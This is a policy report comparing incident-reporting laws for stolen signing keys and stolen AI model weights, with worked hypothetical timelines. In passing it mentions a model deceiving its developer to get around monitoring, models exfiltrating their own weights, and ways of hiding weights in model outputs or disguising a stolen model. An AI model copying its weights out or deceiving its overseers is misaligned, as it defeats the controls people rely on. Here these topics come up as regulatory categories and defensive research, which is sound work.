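India has the shortest deadline. In April 2022 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, directed companies, data centres and public bodies to report listed kinds of incident within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. The list includes unauthorised access to systems or data, compromise of critical information, data breaches and data leaks. It does not name keys, but a stolen signing key fits several of these categories, and an accidentally published one is at least a leak. The duty to report applies even if no money is lost, and however few users are affected.

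A company can report an incident within six hours but can hardly investigate it in that time, and CERT-In accepts that details may follow. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 10 million rupees, and those responsible risk up to a year in prison. CERT-In's position is that foreign companies serving Indian users must also comply.

### Who has to tell the users

Most of these laws require a company to notify only the authorities. The exceptions are NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, which also require it to tell its users or customers.

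| Law | First deadline | Who gets the report | Duty to tell users or customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | 24 hours from awareness | CSIRT or national authority | In some cases, "without undue delay" |
| NIS2, for CAs | 24 hours, full notification | CSIRT or national authority | In some cases, "without undue delay" |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours from awareness | CSIRT and ENISA | Yes, with no fixed number of hours |
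| SEC Item 1.05 | 4 business days from the materiality decision | Investors, in a public filing | No |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | 72 hours from reasonable belief | CISA | No |
| CERT-In direction | 6 hours from noticing | CERT-In | No |

The Cyber Resilience Act imposes the clearest duty to inform users. Once a manufacturer knows of a severe incident, it must tell the affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the incident and how they can protect themselves. It can do this on its website or by contacting people directly. If the manufacturer takes too long, the CSIRT may inform the users itself.

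Under NIS2 a company must, "where appropriate", tell its customers about a significant incident that is likely to disrupt the service it provides. That wording fits a power cut better than a stolen key, because an email service keeps working while a thief uses forged tokens to read the mail. A separate duty, which fits a stolen key better, requires the company to tell customers facing a significant cyber threat what steps they can take. The authorities can also order the company to do this, or to make its own violations public.

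Even the Cyber Resilience Act does not reach everyone at risk. Malware signed with a company's stolen key can run on any computer whose operating system trusts the certificate, including the computers of people who don't have the company's product and so are not its users. Only revoking the certificate or an update from the operating system's maker protects them, and no law in the table requires the company to tell that maker about the theft.

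### A copied key and no misuse yet

A hypothetical company is based and listed in the United States and sells accounting software to businesses there and in the EU. Customers install the software on their own computers. The company keeps its code-signing key in a secure hardware device, but an engineer once left a backup of the key on a server. On 10 November 2026, an intruder copies the backup and its password. The security team confirms this at 09:00 on Tuesday, 1 December, and finds no malware signed with the key.

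The table assumes that the company gives proof to its CA on the same day, takes the full time allowed for each report, and decides a week later that the theft is material.

| Date | What has to happen | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 1 December, 09:00 | The company becomes aware of the theft and must now inform users, with no fixed deadline | Users |
| Wed 2 December, 09:00 | Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act | CSIRT and ENISA |
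| Wed 2 December | The CA revokes the certificate | Anyone whose system checks for revocation |
| Fri 4 December, 09:00 | Notification under the Cyber Resilience Act | CSIRT and ENISA |
| Tue 8 December | The company decides that the theft is material | Nobody outside the company |
| Mon 14 December | Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Investors and the public |
| Mon 4 January 2027 | Final report under the Cyber Resilience Act | CSIRT and ENISA |

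Because the company has no main office in the EU, it first has to work out which country's CSIRT to report to. Under the Act, this is the country where its authorised representative in the EU is based. If it has no representative there, the country is determined by the location of its importer, then its distributor, and finally most of its users. It would be wise to settle this before an incident, because working it out could easily take up much of the first 24 hours.

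Several other duties never arise:

- **NIS2.** The company does not run a cloud service or manage its customers' systems. If it did, it would probably owe a second set of reports on almost the same timetable.
- **The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities.** The intruder did not use a flaw in the product.
- **The EU's data protection law, the GDPR.** A signing key is not personal data. If the intruder also took customer records, the company would normally have 72 hours to tell a data protection authority.
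- **CIRCIA.** The rule is not in force. If it were, and if the theft counted as substantial, a report would be due by 09:00 on 4 December.
- **The CERT-In direction.** The company has no business in India. With Indian customers, it would have had to report by 15:00 on the first day, before any other deadline in the example.

The company would not have to make the SEC filing either if it decided on 8 December that a theft without misuse was not material, but it would have to reassess that decision if signed malware appeared in January.

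The most important decision in the example is which revocation date the company and its CA choose, and none of these laws covers it. If they choose 1 December, any malware that the thief signed and timestamped in the previous three weeks stays trusted. Choosing 10 November avoids this, but the company then has to re-sign every release since that date with a new key. The earlier date is safer, even though it causes customers more trouble and there is no sign of misuse, because the thief may have signed malware that the company has not seen.

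By 2 December the thief had held the key for 22 days. The company did not know about the theft for the first 21, so the reporting deadlines made no difference.

### One theft, several reports

At the example company, the same few people have to write three reports to European authorities, a notice to users and a filing for investors while they find out what the intruder did. A bigger company with a cloud service would also have to file NIS2 reports. Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026) warns that NIS2 duties run in parallel with those under the Cyber Resilience Act. An American defence contractor would have to report to the Department of War within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

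Industry has complained about this for years. In the United States, many commenters on the CIRCIA proposal asked CISA for clearer definitions, less work and a better fit with other federal rules. CISA said in the government's regulatory agenda that it was considering these comments and examining options for the final rule, MeriTalk reports. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

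The proposal's one concrete answer is that a company need not report to CISA if it has already reported to another federal agency that has an agreement to share the information. This should help defence contractors and banks. It will do little for the company in the example, because an investor filing due days after a materiality decision is a poor substitute for a technical report due within 72 hours. Reports to European authorities do not qualify for the exemption.

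The European Commission has proposed a single entry point where a company could file its reports under several laws at once, but this is not law. It is separate from the platform for Cyber Resilience Act reports, which is already running but handles only that Act.

Six of the governments that the proposal would affect opposed it. After a technical workshop in February 2026, the slides in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) recorded that a single entry point could accommodate the various legal and national requirements. A month later, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) argued that it would make matters worse. The six governments wrote that most companies operate in one or a few countries and already have a trusted national CSIRT that helps them during an attack. They also feared that a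 single database of everyone's weaknesses would attract attackers. They preferred a website showing companies where to report, followed by work on common deadlines, templates and definitions.

A database of stolen-key reports raises a serious security concern. A report filed within 24 hours may describe a key that software still accepts, and anyone who broke into the database could learn which companies had noticed a theft and which had not yet revoked their keys. But the same concern applies to the Cyber Resilience Act's platform, which already collects such reports from across the EU.

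The governments got most of what they wanted in the position that the Council, which represents them, agreed on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) reports that this position would replace the single EU portal with one entry point in each country and an EU information page. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has adopted its own position, so the final law may differ.

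A shared portal would save companies from entering the same facts twice, but the laws would still differ on what to report and when. The Council's text would create a new mismatch by giving companies 96 hours to report a personal data breach, while NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act keep their 72-hour notifications (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). The six governments were right to put common deadlines and definitions first. For stolen keys, a portal would help less than a common rule that companies must report the confirmed copying of a signing key, whether or not anyone has used it.

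## AI laws that name model weights

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that lists the theft of model weights among the incidents an AI developer must report. None of the three requires a report if a thief copies the weights and nobody is injured. The EU's AI Act leaves weights out of its reporting rule, but a voluntary code that accompanies the Act includes them and calls for a report even if nobody has been injured.

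### California: a theft counts once somebody is injured

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

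- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

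The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. The report need only give the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

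Because the definition requires an injury, a theft that hasn't led to one is not yet a critical safety incident, and the 15 days don't start. If the stolen model contributes to an injury a year later, the 15 days start when the developer discovers that. The developer may never find out, because it can't see what happens on the thief's machines.

The 24-hour rule has the same gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, so on a literal reading, a developer that knows a thief is about to use the weights in an attack has no duty to warn anyone until the first person is injured. A court might well reject this odd result. But the rule would still apply in some cases under the literal reading, because a deceptive model can pose an imminent risk before it injures anyone, and a theft that has injured one person can threaten others.

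The weights clause also does not cover financial damage. It would not apply if a thief used a stolen model to plan a cyberattack that cost banks $2 billion and injured nobody. The law's definition of catastrophic risk does include damage above $1 billion, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, and a thief who directs the model step by step is providing that oversight. The definition also covers a model "evading the control" of its developer. Someone could argue that a stolen model has done so, though the phrase fits a model that escapes better than one that a person steals.

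If no one is injured, a human thief copying model weights to an outside server is not a reportable incident, but it could be one if the model tricked its developer and copied the weights there itself.

Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services can pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from January 2027 it must produce an anonymised annual summary. The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek it, and only from "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the law. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas NIS2 sets the maximum for essential organisations at 2% or more.

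Other parts of the law could reveal a theft that would otherwise go unreported. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents, and it can be fined for not following it. If a developer promised in its framework to tell the government about any theft, it would have to do so, but it writes the framework itself and can leave that promise out.

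The law also protects certain employees who report dangers to the Attorney General. For this purpose, AGORA's copy defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include thefts of weights that cause property damage. The broader definition helps determine which employees are protected but doesn't widen the company's own duty. An engineer responsible for managing these risks who knew of a quiet theft could go to the Attorney General if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

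### New York's two versions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The 2025 version of New York's act covered thefts of model weights even when no one had been injured. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists triggers that included the theft, misappropriation, accidental release or escape of a frontier model's weights, and unauthorised access to them. The incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer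 then had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division.

That test depends mostly on how dangerous the model is, which the developer should already know from its own evaluations. If those evaluations showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, its theft would be good evidence of increased risk on the day the developer discovered it, whatever the thief did next. With a less capable model, the developer could more easily have argued that the risk had not increased. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gave the theft of a dangerous model as its example of what companies would have to disclose.

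The 2025 wording also expressly addressed accidents. Under the newer laws, a stranger who downloads weights that an employee posted online by mistake has probably gained unauthorised access, but the developer could argue that posting the weights authorised the access.

The amendment replaced all this with California's four categories. The weights clause in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) again requires death or bodily injury. New York kept its 72-hour deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred or from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The amendment also added California's 24-hour rule for imminent risks.

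Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers but, as Cooley notes, has experience with reports of cyber incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the 2025 figures of $10 million and $30 million.

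New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but neither deadline starts if a theft injures nobody.

The new office might be able to fill the gap. Its power to make rules includes considering "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency, and a rule on reporting thefts of weights would fit that wording. Developers would object that an agency shouldn't restore a duty the legislature had just removed. They would have a good case, although the amendment that narrowed the trigger also gave the office this broadly worded power.

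### Illinois: the same trigger, plus an auditor

Illinois became the third state to adopt this kind of law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The incident clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows California's almost word for word, including the requirement of death or bodily injury.

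From 1 January 2027, a developer must report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Unlike New York's law, the Act doesn't mention a formal determination, so a developer can't argue that it was still making one. The 24-hour rule for imminent risks, the exemption from freedom of information requests and the maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million are much the same as New York's.

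Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are following their frameworks, including the parts on securing unreleased weights and responding to incidents. The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary and must describe any material failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with permitted redactions and send that version to the state.

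An auditor might therefore find out about a theft that no law required the developer to report. But the developer might leave the theft out of the published version, because it can remove details to protect its cybersecurity. A theft just after one audit could also go unexamined for most of a year.

### The EU: a short list of harms and a longer code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the American states' threshold. Article 55(1)(c) requires the company that provides such a model to track and document serious incidents. The company must also report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

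Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A quiet theft of model weights doesn't fit this list well. Harm to property comes closest, because weights are expensive and lose some of their value when a rival has them. But the owner still has its copy, and "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" is an odd description of a break-in at the company that built the model. A company relying only on the Act could reasonably conclude that it need not report the theft.

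The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more demanding. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with Article 55. Measure 9.3 of its safety and security chapter sets these deadlines for an initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
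| A serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A signatory therefore has half as long to report stolen weights as to report a death. This makes sense if the aim is prevention, because a theft may lead to further harm, whereas the death has already happened. The American state laws take the opposite approach.

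The phrase "involvement of their model" makes it unclear whether Measure 9.3 covers ordinary theft of weights. The measure applies when that involvement led to the breach, directly or indirectly, and the five days start when the company becomes aware of it. If an intruder uses an employee's stolen password to copy the weights, the model is stolen but does nothing to cause the breach. On a narrow reading, the measure would cover a model that copied itself out, or one that an attacker manipulated into aiding the breach, but not this kind of theft.

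The brackets in "(self-)exfiltration", however, support the broader reading. They show that the drafters wanted to include exfiltration by someone other than the model, most obviously a thief. The brackets could instead refer only to one model stealing another's weights, but that would be a strange case to include while leaving out ordinary theft, particularly as the AI Act's recitals name model theft among the risks that a provider's security should address. The broader reading is better, though the wording leaves enough doubt for a company's lawyers to dispute it.

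After the initial report, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. It is hard to know what "resolved" means for stolen weights. If it means that no unauthorised person still has a copy, the updates could continue indefinitely. A company will probably treat the incident as resolved once it has fixed the security flaw and finished its investigation, which is practical but can be done without finding out where the weights are.

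Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act. A signatory that misses the Code's five-day deadline does not automatically breach the Act, but it would have to show in another way that it reported without undue delay. The Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports.

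### Washington: a statement and some bills

In October 2026 the White House reportedly said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately. A statement like this doesn't create a legal duty, though a developer that ignored it might find it harder to win federal contracts. The president can give orders to federal agencies and have disclosure terms written into government contracts, but only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can impose a general duty on private companies.

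*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Another federal bill, GAAIA, would have allowed 15 days. The FRONTIER Act's triggers matter more than its deadline because three of the four require no harm, so the bill could reach conduct that the states' weights clauses miss.

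The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would leave more to the executive branch. A cabinet secretary would consult developers and security experts, then write regulations deciding which models and companies to cover. Developers wouldn't know whether the law applied to them until those regulations were written, which can take years, as it has for CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022.

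A federal law could also override the state laws. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to pass one, and advised developers that the state laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), a copy of another part of New York's RAISE Act, still gave the same start date of 1 January 2027 when checked on 24 October.

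All three states have prepared for a milder outcome in which federal and state rules coexist. Each can designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, which developers can then follow instead. New York's office would still receive copies of the reports. If Congress passed a rule that covered quiet thefts, the office would receive reports that New York's own law doesn't require.

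### The rules compared

| Rule | When stolen weights are reportable | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or bodily injury results | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if risk to life is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if imminent | Exempt from public records law | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version (replaced) | The theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Attorney General and homeland security division | Not compared here | $10 million, then $30 million |
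| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Death or bodily injury results | 72 hours; 24 hours if risk to life is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if imminent | Exempt from freedom of information law | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Death or bodily injury results | 72 hours; 24 hours if risk to life is imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority if imminent | Exempt from freedom of information law | $1 million, then $3 million |
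| EU AI Act, Article 55 | One of the listed harms results | "Without undue delay" | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Authorities must protect confidential information | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | As under the Act | None of its own |

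### Copied in February, discovered in March

A hypothetical developer in California has annual revenue of $2 billion and offers its best model in New York, Illinois and the EU. It has signed the Code of Practice and isn't listed on a stock exchange. It has found in its own tests that the model, without its safeguards, can give expert-level help with biological weapons.

On 10 February 2027 an intruder uses an employee's password to copy the complete weights. The security team confirms this at 09:00 on Monday, 1 March. There is no sign that anyone has used the copy, and nobody has been injured.

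| Rule | Is a report due? | Who must hear, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Nobody |
| New York's 2025 version, had it survived | Yes | Attorney General and homeland security division, by 09:00 on Thursday 4 March |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 alone | Doubtful | AI Office, "without undue delay" if at all |
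| EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | Probably | AI Office, by Saturday 6 March, with an update by 3 April if the incident is unresolved |
| White House statement | No legal duty | Nobody |

The three American laws that name model weights do not require the developer to report. The developer may still tell the authorities, and it would be reckless not to, but it can't be fined under those laws' incident clauses for failing to do so.

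A law that does not mention weights might require the earliest notice. If the developer has users in India, CERT-In's direction on unauthorised access to data would require a report by 15:00 on the day of discovery. If the developer's service counts as cloud computing under NIS2, and the weights count as data related to that service, an early warning would be due in the EU by 09:00 on Tuesday.

Suppose that on 1 July the police tell the developer that somebody used the stolen model to make a poison that put a man in hospital. Because the theft has now resulted in bodily injury, the developer must report it to New York and Illinois by 4 July and to California by 16 July. If more people are in imminent danger, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Under New York's 2025 version, the state would have known about the theft on 4 March, 122 days before the new deadline. The police already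 know about the poisoning, so much of the eventual report would not be new to the authorities.

### The argument over harm thresholds

Earlier versions of California's bill covered some incidents without requiring an injury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the changes lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". They limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Several business groups still opposed the bill or wanted more amendments, while the AI developer Anthropic supported it.

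The governor had vetoed a more ambitious bill the year before, so a narrow law may well have been the only kind that could be enacted. That explains why the law has a threshold more than it justifies having one, but there are better arguments for a threshold.

One objection to deleting the death-or-injury threshold is that the weights clause would be far too broad without it. The clause covers any "unauthorized access", so an engineer opening a folder without the right permission would count as an incident. A state office with a few staff could spend its time on such lapses and miss a serious theft. This is a good objection to deleting the threshold alone, but lawmakers could solve the problem by also defining the theft more narrowly.

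Supporters can also argue that the current test relies on a fact, the injury, rather than on an opinion about "increased risk". New York's 2025 test did ask developers to judge how dangerous their own models were, and they had a reason to understate the danger. But the current test requires judgement too, because someone has to show that the injury resulted from the theft. That could mean tracing a poison back to advice from a model running on an unknown computer. It is usually easier to determine whether an intruder copied several terabytes of data, since the developer has the logs.

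A third argument for the threshold is that a collection of early reports would attract attackers, a worry that also applies to reports of stolen keys. California's lawmakers responded to this risk by exempting the reports from public records law, so they had less need for the threshold as a second protection. A company could also tell the state that its weights were stolen without describing how the thief got in.

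The main argument against the threshold is that the report comes only after the harm it might have helped prevent. In SB 53's opening findings, the Legislature wrote that prompt reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A stolen model that can help make biological weapons is an emerging risk in the ordinary sense, but the law doesn't require a report of the theft until someone is injured.

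The threshold also gives developers a reason not to investigate. A developer that finds a theft has no duty to report it unless it learns of an injury, so the less it learns about what the thief did, the less likely it is to face a deadline. Most developers would investigate anyway for their own protection, but a reporting law shouldn't discourage them from doing so, especially when only the developer knows there is something to look for.

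Legislators will lack the same information, because the states' annual summaries will cover only incidents that meet the definition. A summary that lists no thefts could mean that nobody stole any weights or that nobody traced an injury to a theft. The summaries therefore will not help anyone judge later whether the threshold is too high.

Rules for signing keys have no harm threshold. The 24-hour revocation rule and the Cyber Resilience Act both apply even if the thief hasn't used the key. Unlike keys, weights can't be revoked, which weakens the case for a very short deadline but doesn't explain why the duty to disclose should depend on an injury.

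A better trigger would be the confirmed copying of all or most of a frontier model's weights to somewhere outside the developer's control, whether or not harm has occurred or is expected. This would exclude cases where an engineer merely had the wrong permissions, and developers wouldn't have to judge how dangerous their own models are. It would also require few reports, since RAND counted at most two irreversible leaks of leading models up to 2024. The hardest cases would be partial copies and thefts that the developer suspects but can't confirm. A test like New York's original one would still be useful for those, because the state should require less certainty before a report is due when the model is more dangerous.

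## How a compromise is noticed and when the clock starts

No reporting deadline for stolen keys or weights starts until somebody learns of the theft, so a thief can use the copy for months without anyone missing a deadline. The rules also differ on how sure a company must be before the clock starts, and that difference can delay a report by more time than the deadline allows.

### How stolen keys come to light

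Certificate Transparency logs can expose a thief who uses a stolen intermediate key to issue new certificates, since Chrome and Safari reject any that lack the logs' timestamps. The logs don't help if the victims' software ignores the timestamps, or if the thief uses a site's existing certificate.

Scanners find keys that people post by accident. A private key file usually begins with a standard line of text, so a scanner can search public code for that line. It then computes the matching public key and looks it up in certificate transparency logs to find whose certificate is at risk.

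Outsiders can also find weak keys without searching for any leaked file. In RSA, a common type of key, the public key includes a number n, which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can compute the private key. Factoring a properly made n is impractical, but if faulty software gives two devices the same prime p, their public keys reveal it:

n₁ = p × q₁ and n₂ = p × q₂, so gcd(n₁, n₂) = p

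A computer finds this greatest common divisor in a fraction of a second. In 2012 Nadia Heninger and three colleagues compared millions of public keys in this way and obtained the private keys of 0.5% of the HTTPS servers they scanned. The owners would have found no sign of this in their security logs.

Logs are more useful for detecting forged logins than forged software signatures. An identity server can record every login token it issues, so a token with no matching record is probably a forgery, although someone has to compare the records to notice. A signing device's log won't include signatures made with a stolen copy of the key, because the thief makes them on another machine. The company may then learn of the theft only when an antivirus firm finds malware signed with the stolen key, or when a government agency watching the attackers warns it.

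### How often outsiders notice first

The best regular figures come from *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. They cover targeted attacks of every kind that Mandiant investigated in 2025, not just thefts of keys or weights.

| Who first told the company | Share of cases | Median time the attacker had been inside |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 52% | 9 days |
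| An outside body, such as the police or a security firm | 34% | 26 days |
| The attacker, usually in a ransom note | 14% | 7 days |
| All cases | 100% | 14 days |

Companies learned of 48% of these intrusions from someone else, down from 57% in 2024. When the warning came from outside, including from a ransom note, the attacker had been inside for a median of 25 days. In 2011, outsiders gave the first warning in 94% of cases, and the median time inside was 416 days.

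These figures come from one vendor's own cases, and the mix changes from year to year. The median for external warnings was only 11 days in 2024. The figures leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, so the true median is probably longer. They also don't show that outsiders are slow, because outsiders are left with the cases that the company's staff missed.

These figures also differ from t1 − t0, the time from the theft to its discovery, because they run from the attacker's entry to the detection of the intrusion. The attacker may get in well before copying anything, and someone may detect the intrusion well before anyone knows what the attacker took.

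Intrusions by spies, who have good reason to want signing keys and model weights, went undetected for a median of 122 days. If a thief had a key for that long before the theft was noticed, the company reported it at the deadline, and customers needed another seven days to get protection, cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would shorten customers' exposure from 144 days to 132, about 8%.

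The evidence may be gone by the time the company looks. *M-Trends 2026*, a post by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), describes intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM and stayed for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days. If such an intruder copied a key in the first week, the record would have disappeared some 300 days before anyone searched. Some intruders also wipe logs. The executive edition, *M-Trends 2026 Report* (Mandiant, 2026), warns that companies without proof may have to assume and disclose the worst case.

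### Why stolen weights are harder to spot

A thief who uses a stolen signing key has to send signatures to someone else's computer, but stolen weights can be run in private. No public log records who is running which model, and copying the weights leaves the original file unchanged, so a capable attacker could steal and misuse them without anyone knowing, as SecurityWeek notes.

The best chance of noticing is therefore during the copying, when the size of the weights helps. The time T needed to send a file of size S out of a building at rate R is

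T = S / R

An intruder needs about 2.3 days to send out two terabytes at 10 megabytes per second, and about 463 days at 50 kilobytes per second. A developer that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding its weights therefore gives its staff much longer to notice the transfer, even if nobody recognises what the data is.

RAND's 2024 study sets out five security levels and places hardware-enforced limits of this kind in the fourth. The second level includes logging sensitive interactions and monitoring every copy of the weights, and the third adds automatic detection of unusual behaviour. At the fourth, the developer also tries to steal its own weights to test its defences. The fifth is meant to stop the most determined operations by the most capable states, and RAND described it as "currently not possible".

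Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. The experts also disagreed about whether developers had to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens.

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND says that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery. That is far longer than Mandiant's figure of 122 days for espionage, partly because Mandiant sees only intrusions that someone has found. But RAND's source for "years" is a study of how long unpublished software flaws stay secret, not how long intruders go undetected. RAND's estimate is plausible for the best state operations but poorly supported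 for intrusions in general.

In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic said it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights, so at least one large developer considers such limits workable. An intruder could still steal the weights more slowly by hiding pieces of them in the answers a model sends to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check on those answers that would stretch such a theft from two days to more than a year. The follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), limits false alarms but still misses some very slow leaks.

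The fifth level is still a research project. According to the blog post *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is prototyping a standard for it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the methods used to build models. A thief can learn some of these methods from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so neither file size nor output limits would reveal the loss.

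### Recognising a stolen model

If a suspicious model appears in public, the developer can use a technique called fingerprinting to test whether it descends from the stolen weights. Fingerprinting works best when the developer can examine that model's weights. It is less reliable when the developer can only send questions and read the answers, because answers vary from one attempt to the next (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025).

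A thief can also disguise the model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists ordinary techniques that can hide a model's origin while preserving its main abilities, such as further training, removing some of the weights (pruning) or storing them less precisely. Heavy retraining and pruning weaken fingerprints that rely on the weights. Other weight-based methods raise too many false alarms, according to *SELF* (2025).

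False alarms are a serious problem when a developer searches for a theft it doesn't yet know about. Suppose it tests 10,000 public models, one of which is a stolen copy, with a method that wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models. It will get about 100 false matches and at most one real match. The same test is much more useful when there is already a reason to suspect a particular model.

A developer can get better results by planting a fingerprint before any theft. The method in *ForgetMark* (2026) changes how a model responds to a secret set of questions, which the developer can later put to a suspected copy. In the paper's tests, it identified 100% of the fingerprinted models, and the fingerprint survived moderate further training. Surviving a thief's attempts to remove it is harder, and *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) criticises earlier work for testing mostly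 ordinary changes to a model and neglecting a hostile host.

Even a perfect fingerprint is useful only when the developer has a suspect model to test. It could help the developer confirm an outsider's tip or prove in court where a rival's product came from, but it can't reveal a copy that a spy agency runs internally.

### Five ways to start a clock

The rules use five different phrases for the moment when time starts to run:

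- **"Obtains evidence"**, in the certificate rules, where only the CA's knowledge counts.
- **"Becomes aware"**, in the EU's rules. The European Commission's 2024 regulation under NIS2 explains that a company must assess a suspicious event or an outsider's tip in a timely manner. It is aware once that assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. EU guidelines on personal data breaches use the same test and allow a short investigation first.
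- **"Reasonably believes"**, in CIRCIA and, in slightly different words, the New York and Illinois AI laws. In its 2024 proposal, CISA said that the preliminary analysis should usually take "hours, not days" and that technical staff, rather than executives, would generally do it.
- **"Discovering"**, in California's AI law, which doesn't define the word.
- **"Determines to be material"**, the effect of the SEC's rule for listed companies, which also forbids unreasonable delay in deciding. The SEC has said that deliberately putting off a board committee's meeting beyond the normal time it takes to convene would be unreasonable.

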